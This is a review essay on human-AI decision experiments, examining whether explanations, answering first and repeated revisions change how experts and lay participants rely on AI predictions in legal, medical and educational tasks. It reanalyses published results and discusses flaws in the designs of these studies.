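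The participants had a degree in administration and law, worked in legal jobs and had passed a reading test that about a quarter of applicants failed. Each of the five conditions had 35 to 40 people, and each person judged up to six statements, for 1,108 judgments in total. The AI was Flan-T5-3B, a small language model that the researchers had trained further on such contracts. It is weak by current standards, but it was right on about 89% of the test statements.

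Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues slowed participants down by hiding the AI's prediction until participants asked for it, making them wait 30 to 70 seconds before they could ask, and keeping them from moving on for 90 seconds. In some conditions, the researchers also gave participants the role of a legal assistant, an invented record of past mistakes and an "I don't know" option. Participants had at most seven minutes per statement. In a small trial without AI or a time limit, four out of five people judged a long contract correctly, and the researchers reasoned that experts with unlimited time would have little use for the AI.

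After this first answer, two of the conditions added an explanation and asked for a final answer. One explanation highlighted the words that had mattered most to the prediction. The other showed the three training contracts that had influenced it most, also with highlights. Nobody had to answer before the prediction became available. The researchers considered asking for three answers but decided that this would be a burden, and that people would be less likely to change their minds by the third. The experiment therefore starts at what is usually stage 2 and can't show how much the prediction itself changed people's answers.

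### What the highlights changed

| Condition | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | 76.0% | 28.1% |
| Role, record and "I don't know" added | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Feedback after each statement also added | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| Feedback and highlights | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| Feedback and influential contracts | 86.3% | 15.4% |

The last two rows are best compared with the third, because all three conditions included feedback. In that comparison, the explanations made little difference when the AI was right. The drop when it was wrong amounts to roughly three answers, and looks large only because the AI made about 26 mistakes per condition. In every condition, people using the AI did worse than the AI alone.

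A separate breakdown compares the answers before and after people saw highlights. It covers more cases than one condition could supply, so it probably combines both kinds of explanation. In about 46 cases the person had been wrong and the AI right, and 11 of these people switched to the correct answer. In 8 cases the person had been right and the AI wrong, and 3 switched to the AI's mistake. But in 323 cases both had been right, and 15 people then moved to a wrong answer. That makes 11 changes for the better and 18 for the worse, a difference that chance could easily produce. (The breakdown leaves out cases where both were wrong at first, in which a change could only have helped.)

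Without a control condition in which people were asked again but shown nothing new, we can't tell whether the 15 people who abandoned a correct answer were reacting to the highlights. Some may not have looked at the prediction before their first answer, since people in the conditions without explanations revealed it for only 3.3 to 3.8 of their six statements. The explanation screen seems to have shown the prediction too, so anyone who had left it hidden would have seen the prediction and the highlights at the same time.

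All three devices took effect before people gave their first answer. Nothing made people study the explanation, and the researchers did not measure whether they did, but a smaller follow-up gives some idea. Forty-three people were warned that the AI had probably made a mistake, then judged statements it had got wrong. They rated the explanations' influence on their decisions as slight to moderate. Those who described how the highlights had helped mostly said they had found the relevant passage faster. The AI had apparently identified the right clause but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, so a highlight could help people find the clause without revealing the error.

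The follow-up also casts doubt on the column for AI mistakes. Several participants complained that the official answers were wrong. One of the researchers checked 29 judgments and changed the official answer for 11 of them. With the revised answers, the participants' F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 34.9% to 79.4%. The rise is exaggerated, because the researcher changed an answer only after agreeing with the participant's reasoning. Still, some of the "wrong" predictions that people failed to reject in the main experiment were probably right.

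Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues conclude that experts probably don't need more information alongside the prediction, because a person who has put in the effort needed to judge a contract well no longer needs the AI. The researchers would rather have the AI handle most statements by itself and pass the doubtful ones to a person. They estimate that experts would take 14 hours to review only the AI's mistakes, compared with 123 hours to review every statement. That assumes a perfect way of spotting the mistakes, and their best system caught 30% of them. Explanations might still help improve such a system, but in their tests, adding highlights made it catch fewer mistakes.

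### An instruction that almost nobody followed

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare explanation formats and came across the problem of unread explanations by accident. Participants looked at data on a university student, such as grades and unpaid fees, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. They then saw the AI's prediction, in most cases with an explanation, and gave a final answer. Because the prediction and explanation appeared together, participants could revise their answer only once.

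The analysis covers 283 people, each of whom judged 15 students. One group saw no explanation. The others saw how much each fact had counted towards the prediction, shown as coloured highlights in the data table, a bar chart or text.

In the second round of the study, one of the explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, against the AI's advice. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it. The recorded times also suggest that people read little. In 45% of cases, they gave their final answer within five seconds. One of the text explanations is about 265 words long, which takes roughly a minute to read.

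The participants seem to have taken the task seriously, although the researchers first thought they had not. The participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's prediction. Final answers given in less than two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds, presumably because people spent longer on harder cases.

The 87% figure probably overstates how many people ignored explanations in general. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone who saw it had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on. Some may also have read the instruction and refused to enter an answer they knew was wrong. Spillner and colleagues accept that the test was badly designed for measuring whether people took the task seriously.

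### Why disagreements matter most

People took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, and they almost never abandoned an answer that the AI supported. Spillner and colleagues therefore argue that when people form a quick opinion, researchers can test the content of an explanation only in cases where the AI contradicts that opinion. Keeping only those cases greatly reduces the amount of useful data. The published rates imply that the person and the AI disagreed in about 38% of cases, or fewer than six per participant. Even an experiment with thousands of decisions can contain few that help show whether the explanation was any good.

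The argument is right about most decisions but goes slightly too far. If a person and an AI make the same mistake, an absurd reason in the AI's explanation could alert the person to it, and analysing only disagreements would miss this. Explanations can also change confidence without changing the answer. In the contract study, more people moved away from an answer they shared with the AI than switched to the AI's answer, though the explanation may not have been the reason.

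When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 43% of the time: 48% when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues report that, compared with no explanation, a text explanation multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and a bar chart by 4.9. Odds ratios exaggerate the difference in how often people switched. For example, if 30% of people would switch without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 6.5 raises that to 74%, about two and a half times as many.

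The text also had a much weaker effect on people with experience of AI. Among people without that experience, those who read a text switched in 77% of disagreements where the AI was right and 73% where it was wrong, so the text persuaded them but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad.

Another possible reason for the difference between formats is that the texts and bar charts accompanied more convincing predictions. The groups with highlights or no explanation took part in the first round, in which the researchers scripted the AI's output. The groups with texts or bar charts took part in the second, in which a real statistical model generated the predictions. Both AIs were right about 73% of the time, but they may have made mistakes on different students.

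### Where people look

Decision times can show that someone was too quick to have read everything, but not what a slower person read. Eye tracking gives a more direct record. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) used it with 16 staff at one German hospital, 12 of whom planned shifts as part of their job. The software suggested six changes to a schedule, such as giving a nurse a day off, and participants accepted or declined each one. Everyone did this once without explanations and once with them, in the form of short notes such as "reduction of overstaffing". The order varied between participants.

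| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the advice area (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the schedule (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decisions, 1 to 7 (mean) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Both shifts in viewing time were statistically significant, but neither acceptance nor confidence changed significantly. Participants spent about 162 seconds on average across the three tracked areas in both versions, so the extra time on the advice seems to have come from time spent on the schedule.

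Rollwagen and colleagues read this as a warning. They think participants used the explanation instead of checking the schedule themselves, and were reassured by having it without weighing what it said. They compare it to a "placebic" explanation, which works because people respond to being given a reason, whatever the reason is.

That is possible, but the evidence fits a more favourable account equally well. A planner who reads "reduction of overstaffing" knows what to look for and may need less time to check the suggestion. To distinguish between the two accounts, the researchers would have needed suggestions that were clearly good or bad, or a comparison with notes that contained no real reason. The eye-tracking data also combine the advice and its explanation into one area, so they can't show how long anyone looked at the explanation. Some participants never noticed the explanations.

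With 16 people, the study could have missed a moderate change in acceptance. Nobody decided on the suggestions before seeing the explanations, so it was also not a staged experiment. The schedule was partly invented, and the advice came from fixed rules. The result is best taken as evidence that explanations can redirect attention, but it is still unclear what people do once their attention has shifted.

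An earlier experiment did record decisions before and after the advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) had 19 intensive-care doctors prescribe drugs for simulated patients, then revise their doses after seeing an AI recommendation with four explanations. The doctors looked at the AI's screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Each explanation received about 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the study was too small to test this difference properly.

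The doctors seem to have noticed dangerous advice without turning to the explanations. The number of fixations had no clear relation to how far they moved towards the AI's dose, measured as the weight of advice, and they did not look longer at the explanations they later rated as useful. Asking people whether an explanation helped is therefore a poor substitute for recording whether they looked at it.

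*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Fifty-six people with clinical training looked for fluid around the lungs on 24 chest X-rays, with AI advice that was wrong on six. Half could open a card that named a region to check and the signs to look for there. When the AI was wrong, this group looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often than the others did, and spent longer on the X-ray. The cards did not simply make people accept more of the advice.

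Attention moved towards the evidence in this study but away from it in the nurse-scheduling study. A likely reason is that people can accept a note's reason for a change instead of checking it themselves, whereas a card with advice on where to look prompts them to check. The researchers had written the card's advice in advance, so it didn't explain how the AI had reached its answer. Looking back at the X-ray is only useful if it leads to better diagnoses, but Han and colleagues treated the gaze measures as their main outcomes.

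### Making people work through the steps

Making people go through the AI's reasoning themselves is a more forceful way to get them to engage with it. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tried this with 233 people who checked ten factual claims against extracts from Wikipedia. The AI split each claim into three parts, judged each part and combined the results. For example, it split a claim about a trade treaty into three questions: whether the treaty exists, whether it covers services and whether all members of the World Trade Organization have joined it.

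All participants judged each claim before seeing the AI's verdict and could revise their judgment afterwards. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group judged each claim as a whole and then saw only the AI's verdict. The second did the same but also saw the AI's answers to the claim's three parts. The third had to judge the three parts themselves before seeing the AI's answers. The fourth did the same as the third and also rated how useful each extract was.

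The steps in the last two groups are parts of the task, not the stages of a multistage protocol, and participants completed them before seeing any of the AI's answers. The experiment can still show whether working through the reasoning helps.

Averaging the published results for each claim gives the following final accuracy:

| | Verdict only | AI's steps shown | Judged the parts first | Judged the parts and rated extracts |
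|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (7 claims) | 86.5% | 85.7% | 79.7% | 74.4% |
| AI wrong (3 claims) | 34.0% | 24.4% | 34.4% | 32.2% |
| All 10 claims | 70.7% | 67.3% | 66.1% | 61.8% |

He and colleagues conclude that judging the parts can help when the AI's advice is misleading, but the result depends on the comparison group. On the three misleading claims, people who judged the parts first did 10 points better than people who only saw the AI's steps, but no better overall than people who saw only the verdict. Compared with the verdict-only group, they did better on a claim about a moth (26% right against 9%) and much worse on another claim (15% against 33%).

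The AI's steps seem to have made its mistakes more convincing, and working through the parts undid most of this. When people had started with the right answer and the AI contradicted them, they kept their answer 73% of the time if they saw only the verdict, 47% if they saw the AI's steps, and 65% if they had judged the parts themselves. But those who had judged the parts also rejected more of the AI's correct advice.

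The researchers also found that the method worked better for people who judged the parts accurately. In the last two groups, the more accurate half scored 70% on the full claims and the less accurate half scored 58%. This is weak evidence for the method, since people who are good at checking parts of a claim are probably also good at checking whole claims. Even the more accurate half did no better than the average person who saw only the verdict.

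The participants who rated the extracts had to consider the evidence for every part, but they had the lowest accuracy of any group and reported the highest mental demand. Engaging more with the evidence is clearly not enough if it wears people out or if they draw the wrong conclusions from what they read.

### What a null result means when the explanation went unread

If an explanation has no effect on people who don't use it, its average effect in an experiment is:

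average effect = share of cases where people use it × average effect when they use it

If reading an explanation raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, but people read it in only 20% of cases, the average gain is 2 points. Most experiments so far would have missed a gain of that size, and even the 2024 melanoma result, one of the more precise ones, is compatible with it.

A null result is therefore useful to a hospital deciding whether to add explanations to its software, because the hospital needs the average effect, including the cases where staff ignore them. This holds if staff would give the explanations as little attention in practice as they did in the experiment. But the result provides little evidence about whether the reasons themselves were good, and a developer shouldn't reject a type of explanation because of an experiment in which few people read it.

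It would also be wrong to assume that the explanation would have worked if people had read it. Comparing readers with non-readers can't settle this, because people choose when to read. They look longer when the case is hard or the AI has contradicted them, so readers could end up less accurate even if reading helped.

The formula can also fail because seeing that an explanation exists might influence people even if they don't read it. Researchers could test this directly by giving randomly chosen participants an explanation from a different case. If these participants switched to the AI's answer as often as the others, the explanation's content was not what persuaded them, however long they had looked at it.

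## Student dropout predictions: whether deciding first changes what explanations do

In most of the experiments so far, participants answered before they saw the AI's prediction, and answering first may change how people treat the prediction and its explanation. Spillner and colleagues tested this in *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026) by randomly assigning people to answer first or to see the prediction straight away.

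Participants used a table of facts to predict whether a university student would graduate or drop out, the same task as in the group's 2025 paper. Everyone judged the same 15 students in random order and got no feedback until the end. About half the participants in each version saw an explanation with the AI's prediction. A total of 298 people finished, in four groups of 72 to 78.

Simple models were right about more than 95% of these students, while people in a pilot were right about 70%, so participants would have had little reason to disagree with a real AI. Spillner and colleagues therefore scripted the predictions and made four of the 15 wrong (an accuracy of 73%). They generated the explanations with fixed rules, which picked the three facts about each student that best fitted the prediction, listed them, and highlighted them in green or red in the table. When a prediction was wrong,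 participants saw the three facts that best supported the wrong answer.

The two groups who answered first appear to be the same 146 people who had no explanation or highlighting in the research team's 2025 paper, since the group sizes match exactly. The two papers are not independent evidence about how people behave after a first answer.

### Agreement and overreliance

| | All participants | Effect of answering first |
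|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 73.3% | Slightly higher (p = 0.06) |
| Overreliance | about 50% | Higher (p = 0.001) |
| Switch rate | 34.7% (answer-first groups only) | No comparison possible |
| Reported trust (1 to 5) | 3.22 | No overall difference |

The paper gives no agreement or switch rates for the separate groups and shows their overreliance only in a chart. The 50% in the table follows from the final accuracy, which was 73%, and the agreement rate, which was practically the same. With only two options, a person who agrees with the AI is right when it is right and wrong when it is wrong, so the two rates can be equal only if people accepted half of the wrong predictions.

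The abstract states that there was "no evidence" that answering first reduces overreliance, while the introduction states that it increased overreliance. Both statements are based on how often people agreed with the AI on the four students it got wrong. The introduction is more accurate, because the abstract's statement is true but leaves out that people agreed with these wrong predictions significantly more often when they answered first. The difference across all 15 students was not significant.

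The regression coefficient for overreliance, 0.46, means that answering first multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6. With an average of 50%, the rate would be roughly 44% for people who saw the prediction at once and 56% for people who answered first, a difference of about half a student out of the four. Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance in either version.

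Four students are not many to generalise from. The regression allows for some students being harder to predict than others, but it assumes that answering first has the same effect for all of them. If one or two students produced most of the increase, another set of 15 might not show it. The measure also counts people who would have made the AI's mistake unaided. Including them inflates the 50%, but random assignment should make such people equally common in both versions, so it doesn't explain the difference.

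The signs of the published coefficients are also hard to reconcile. In the trust analysis, they fit the paper's description only if people who saw the prediction at once were coded as 1. With the same coding in the reliance analysis, the positive coefficient of 0.46 would mean that answering first *reduced* overreliance. The text and the chart caption both describe an increase, so the two analyses were probably coded differently. The percentages for each group would be worth publishing because the main finding depends on the sign of the reliance coefficient.

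### When explanations raised trust

Reported trust is the one measure with published averages for all four groups:

| | Prediction shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| Explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |

Explanations were associated with a 0.14-point rise in trust among people who had answered first and a 0.16-point fall among those who had not. The difference between these effects was significant (p < 0.01). The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, run from about −0.05 to 0.33 for the rise and from −0.37 to 0.05 for the fall. So there is reasonable evidence that the effect of an explanation depended on whether people had answered first, but not that it was positive in one group or negative in the other. The paper's conclusion that explanations helped trust only when people had decided first goes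 a little further than the data.

One possible reason is that people who have just made up their minds can recognise their own reasoning in the three highlighted facts. Spillner and colleagues suggest a similar reason why people who felt they knew the subject trusted the AI more when they had answered first. People who felt less sure of their knowledge trusted it more when they saw the prediction immediately.

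If a researcher had run only the answer-first half of this experiment, the best estimate would have been that explanations raise trust by 0.14 points. A larger sample might have made that result significant, and the researcher might then have recommended explanations to a university whose software shows the prediction as soon as a file opens. In that setting, this experiment's best estimate is that explanations lower trust by 0.16 points. Adding participants to the answer-first half would not reveal this problem. The researcher would need a second group that sees the prediction without answering first.

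This is a reason for caution about trust more than about decisions. Spillner and colleagues did not find that the format significantly changed the effect of explanations on overreliance, though the study could have missed a modest difference. Their answer-first groups also saw the prediction and the explanation together, so the experiment can't show what happens when the explanation comes in a separate third stage. Explanations also don't always raise trust in staged experiments. Trust rose slightly among the clinicians judging melanomas but, if anything, fell among the sonographers.

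### Radiologists who rarely revised

Earlier experiments had mostly suggested that people follow an AI less after answering first. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside each X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the AI's results and could revise their answers. The AI gave a confidence figure for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above, but gave no reasons.

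Radiologists' final decisions matched the AI in 91% of cases when they saw its results from the start and in 89% when they answered first (one-sided p = 0.04). Agreement was high mainly because most findings are absent in most dogs. For findings that the AI flagged, agreement was 71% and 65%, respectively (one-sided p = 0.07).

The radiologists who answered first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of 10,560 decisions, about 5% of those where they had disagreed with it. In 47 of these, they added a finding that the AI had flagged and they had missed. The AI flagged about 1,160 findings for these eight radiologists, so their rate on flagged findings must have been about 61% before they saw its results.

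That lets us compare the two formats' estimates of the same AI's influence. Among radiologists who decided first, the rate rose from 61% to 65% when they revised their decisions after seeing the AI's flags, a gain of 4 points. Among those who saw the flags from the start, the rate was 71%, which is 10 points above the initial 61%. With so few radiologists, both the 10-point estimate and its difference from the 4-point estimate are imprecise. But a staged experiment could clearly understate how much a prediction influences people who see it straight away.

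Overall, the radiologists who saw the AI's results at once were more influenced by them but only slightly more accurate. They were right 91% of the time, compared with 90% for those who answered first and 94% for the AI. For findings on which experts seldom disagree, Fogliato and colleagues found that the radiologists who answered first were right slightly less often than the others when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and slightly more often when it was wrong (66% against 62%).

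The radiologists who answered first did not take noticeably longer, but they seem to have liked the process less. They found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group (p = 0.11), and rated it lower for speeding up their work (p = 0.05).

### Forcing people to think

The idea that answering first protects people from an AI's mistakes draws heavily on *To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). They argued that people seldom examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is any good. A "cognitive forcing" design interrupts this habit and makes people think at the moment of decision.

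Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 participants to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions that were right 75% of the time. In the three forcing designs, participants answered first and then updated their answer, waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. The researchers compared these with two designs that showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Each person used two designs, drawn at random from a larger set.

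When the AI was wrong, people followed its choice of ingredient 64% of the time with the immediate designs and 48% with the forcing designs (p = 0.003). The 48% is an average over all three forcing designs, so it does not isolate the effect of answering first. The paper reports no significant differences among the three and does not give their separate rates. For the complete answer, including the substitute, overreliance was 30% with the immediate designs and 26% with the forcing designs, and the difference was not significant.

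Forcing also did not make people more accurate overall. They picked the right ingredient 57% of the time, against 56% with the immediate designs. They did much better when the AI was wrong (27% against 8%), so the averages imply that they did about 5 points worse when it was right. Even the 27% was well below the 49% people achieved on the same questions with no AI.

Two later experiments tested the effect of answering first on its own, with weaker results. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles about prescribing medicine to aliens. In their second experiment, with 316 people, overreliance without a timer was 36% when people answered first and 41% when they didn't. With a timer, it was 44% and 59%, and only this difference was significant. Answering first may help most when people would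 otherwise be tempted to copy the AI to save time.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 260 people to judge defendants in nine criminal cases, three of them with misleading AI advice. Among people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment, 21.1% went along with at least one of the three mistakes, compared with 24.2% of those who saw the assessment first (p = 0.545).

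None of these experiments found the increase that Spillner and colleagues report. The tasks differ in many ways, so it is hard to know why. Their student cases had two possible answers, and the AI was only slightly better than the participants, whereas a person choosing an ingredient had about ten options and was usually wrong without help.

### Attachment to the first answer, or more careful thought

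Researchers have two main explanations for why people might follow an AI less after answering first. The first is commitment, meaning that people want to stay consistent with the answer they recorded or don't want to reopen work they have finished. The second is that answering first makes people think the case through, which gives them something to check the AI's answer against. Commitment should make people resist good and bad advice alike, while careful thought should mainly help them resist bad advice.

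The radiologists' behaviour looks more like commitment. They barely revised, and the small differences in accuracy were in the direction you would expect if they had given the AI less weight, whether it was right or wrong. Fogliato and colleagues point to the effort of revisiting a completed analysis, which would be considerable with 33 findings per image.

Some of the student data are consistent with this. Spillner and colleagues (2025) report that the odds of switching to the AI's answer fell by 18% with each doubling of the time people spent on their first answer. They interpret this as attachment to a choice people had thought about in detail. Slow first answers were no more accurate than quick ones (65% were correct after more than 20 seconds, and 65% after less than two), so people were not holding on to better answers. But the study did not assign these times at random, and people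 may have spent longer on students whose outcomes were harder to predict.

Confidence is another possible sign of commitment. In Cohen and colleagues' staged study, more confident puzzle solvers adopted the AI's answer less often, even after accounting for whether they or the AI was right. However, they might have rejected it just as often without recording anything.

Buçinca and colleagues' results fit careful thought better than a wish to stay consistent with a first answer. Their forcing designs changed people's answers much more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. People in the waiting design recorded no first answer to stay consistent with, yet they did not differ significantly from those who answered first. This is suggestive, but a comparison among three fairly small groups could easily miss a real difference.

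People's commitment to their first answer can't be very strong in every task. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, 49 of 74 people judged a defendant correctly before seeing a misleading assessment from the AI, but only 32 gave the correct verdict afterwards. Ten of the 74 ended up with the AI's verdict, so at least some of those who gave up the correct verdict must have moved to the middle option, a "medium" probability of guilt.

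Neither explanation predicts that answering first would *increase* overreliance. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had spent time on their own answer were more open to the AI's, but this fits poorly with their finding that slower first answers were associated with less switching. People may instead treat agreement as confirmation. Someone who picks the wrong answer and then sees the AI pick it too has little reason to reconsider, whereas someone who sees the AI's answer first might still check and reject it. If so, the increase should come mainly from students about whom people tend to make the same mistake as the AI even without seeing its answer. Spillner and colleagues could check this with their existing data.

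Separating the effects of commitment and careful thought would require a new experiment. Everyone would study the case for the same length of time before seeing the AI's prediction. One group would only look at the case, a second would write down the evidence for each option without choosing, and a third would record an answer. If commitment matters, the third group should be the most reluctant to accept the AI's answer, including when it is right. If careful thought helps, the second group should reject the AI's mistakes at least as often as the third. Showing half of each group an explanation would test whether the explanation's effect depends on having recorded an answer or only on having thought about the case.

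## Separating the effect of an explanation from the effect of deciding again

At the last stage of a multistage experiment, some people would change their answers even without an explanation, just because they had another chance. Suppose researchers ran four versions of one experiment. In all four, people decide alone and then see the AI's prediction. The accuracy figures are invented:

| | One answer after the prediction | A second answer after the prediction |
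|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 72% |
| Explanation | 74% | 75% |

In the bottom left version, people see the prediction and the explanation together. In the bottom right version, they answer after the prediction, then see the explanation and answer again. An ordinary multistage experiment measures only the 70% (stage 2) and the 75% (stage 3). The change of 5 points has several parts:

change at the last stage = effect of the explanation + effect of another attempt + effect of time and practice + interaction

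The explanation adds 4 points for people who see it with the prediction (74 − 70). Another attempt adds 2 points, including the effect of any time and practice that come with it (72 − 70). The interaction is the remainder, 5 − 4 − 2 = −1. It is negative here because the explanation and the extra attempt correct some of the same mistakes.

There are two reasonable measures of how much the explanation helped, and the standard experiment gives neither. The explanation added 4 points for people who answered once after the prediction, and 3 points (75 − 72) for people who were going to answer again anyway. A hospital whose software shows everything at once needs the first figure, while a psychologist who wants to know whether reasons can change the mind of someone who has already considered the AI's answer needs the second.

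### Second thoughts

People don't always give the same estimate when they answer a question again. Steegen and colleagues (2014) repeated an experiment in which Vul and Pashler (2008) had asked people to guess the same facts twice. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than a single guess, much as a crowd's average tends to be more accurate than its members' individual guesses. In the original experiment, averaging helped more when people made the second guess three weeks later instead of immediately, presumably because they had forgotten the first guess and thought about the question again.

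The arithmetic is simple. Call the part of a person's error that stays the same on every attempt *s*, and the part that varies *f*. Then:

average squared error of one estimate = s² + f²

average squared error of the mean of two estimates = s² + f²/2

If *s* is 12 days and *f* is 9 days (invented figures), a sonographer's typical error is 15 days for one estimate and 13.6 for the average of two. This 1.4-day gain happens to match the improvement in the last stage of the fetal-age experiment. Second thoughts probably don't explain that result, because the sonographers would have had to remember their estimates for 65 images from at least a day earlier. People who revise an answer immediately can remember and adjust it, but they have had only seconds to think of anything new. Second thoughts can therefore make an explanation look more useful than it is, but they help most when people remember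 their earlier answer and have had time to think of something new, and those conditions rarely occur together.

People choosing between fixed options seem to rarely change their answer without a reason. In Spillner and colleagues' 2025 paper on student dropout, people moved away from an answer the AI had just supported in only 0.68% of cases. But the AI's support had just reassured those people. Someone who knows that the AI disagrees has a reason to keep wondering, and might switch at the second opportunity after keeping their answer at the first.

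### Memory, practice and getting used to the AI

Memory mostly hides the effect of an explanation, because people who remember their earlier answer can repeat it and may also feel committed to it. In *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018) examined how radiologists running observer-performance experiments had dealt with this problem. Of the 110 experiments they examined, 68 had a design that memory could affect. The median gap between viewings was 14 days. In 15 of the 68, at least one condition came at the same point in the order for everyone, so any advantage of being seen second always went to the same condition.

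Haygood and colleagues review earlier research suggesting that people have a weak memory for medical images. After gaps of a few minutes to a few days, people recognised images slightly more often than chance, and one study found memory effects after two days. After 50 days, people had no conscious memory of the images. The 24-hour minimum in the fetal-age experiment was therefore short. The two-week minimum in the melanoma experiments was typical of the field but may not have been long enough for people to forget the images.

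Practice tends to make an explanation look more helpful than it is, because people may also get better at the task by repeating it. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection* (the 2003 mammography study) considers a related problem. Doctors always read the breast X-rays first without computer marks and then with them, so they may have done better the second time because they had already seen the images. The paper argues that the doctors read quickly and that remembering an image doesn't necessarily make a judgment more accurate. This answers the concern about memory but doesn't rule out an effect of practice.

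People also get used to the AI itself. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, had 47 participants read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation. The AI's prediction was on the screen from the start and was right four times out of five. Without explanations, agreement with the AI rose by about 0.22 percentage points per biography, or 11 points over the series. The average time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10 among participants who did the series in one sitting. Overreliance rose in three of the four groups and fell slightly in the fourth, which had no explanations and did the task in ten short sessions.

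Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether people had come to trust the AI or were tired of the task. The distinction hardly matters for a multistage experiment, since either would raise agreement at whichever stage comes last. The clinicians in the 2024 melanoma experiment had judged 15 lesions with the AI before they saw any explanations. A rise of 0.22 points per case would add about 3 points over 15 cases, which could account for the whole 2.4-point rise in their agreement at the explanation stage. But the rate may not carry over, because diagnosing melanoma is very different from guessing occupations and at least two weeks separated the stages.

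An immediate-revision design largely avoids this problem, but delayed-revisit and new-case designs don't. Familiarity can also reduce reliance, if people see the AI make obvious mistakes or grow tired of its advice. Researchers seldom check for either effect. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that behaviour changes with repeated use.

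### The hint in a repeated question

In ordinary conversation, a person who asks the same question twice often suspects that the first answer was wrong. A participant who interprets the repeated question in stage 3 this way will look for a different answer. If there are only two options and the participant has disagreed with the AI, the only other answer is the AI's, and it will look as if the explanation caused the switch.

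This hint should fade once people notice that they are asked again in every case, including the easy ones. It should be strongest in the first few cases, or in a study that repeats the question only after a disagreement. There is little direct evidence of how much it matters in experiments with AI. Researchers can easily weaken it by telling people at the start that they will answer every question three times, whether or not they are right.

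### The people who still disagree

The people who were easiest to persuade have already switched by the time the explanation appears, so the explanation looks weaker than it would if people saw it earlier.

Suppose there are 1,000 initial disagreements. In 300 of them, the person is open to persuasion and will switch 90% of the time when given any reason to reconsider. In the other 700, the person is firm and will switch 5% of the time. Everyone gets two equally persuasive prompts in a row. (These numbers are invented too.)

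| | Initial disagreements | Switch at the first prompt | Still disagree | Switch at the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to persuasion | 300 | 270 | 30 | 27 |
| Firm | 700 | 35 | 665 | 33 |
| Total | 1,000 | 305 (30.5%) | 695 | 60 (8.6%) |

The second prompt is exactly as persuasive as the first, but its switch rate is less than a third as high. The neurosurgeons switched at rates very similar to these (31% after the prediction and 8% after the heatmap), so the heatmap could have been as persuasive as the prediction.

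### What radiologists learned from computer aids

Radiologists have faced a version of this problem for decades with software that marks suspicious spots on scans. To measure what the software adds, they can use *sequential reading*, an immediate-revision design in which a doctor reads a scan alone and then right away again with the marks. The alternative is *independent reading*, in which the doctor reads the scan with and without the marks in separate sessions. This is called a cross-over design if half the scans start with the marks and half without.

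The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts both sequential and cross-over designs. Its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives manufacturers non-binding advice on testing software that detects abnormalities. It suggests sequential reading for software that doctors will consult after their own reading, and a cross-over design for software they can consult throughout. If doctors read the same scans in more than one session, FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions, or evidence that a different gap is suitable.

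The guidance also describes two ways sequential reading can make the software look better than it is. Doctors spend extra time on each scan when they read it again, and the extra time may help them even if the software's marks don't. They may also report too little at first, knowing that they will get a second chance. The cross-over design avoids these problems, but its results have more random variation because doctors read the same scan differently on different days.

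Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues (2010) measured this trade-off in *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection*. In the larger of their two datasets, 19 people looked for polyps in bowel scans from 100 patients. The researchers had an unaided reading from a separate session and another from immediately before the aided reading:

| | Unaided, separate session | Unaided, just before the marks | With the marks |
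|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve, by bowel segment | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.758 |
| Patients with polyps correctly identified | 46.6% | 48.7% | 52.1% |

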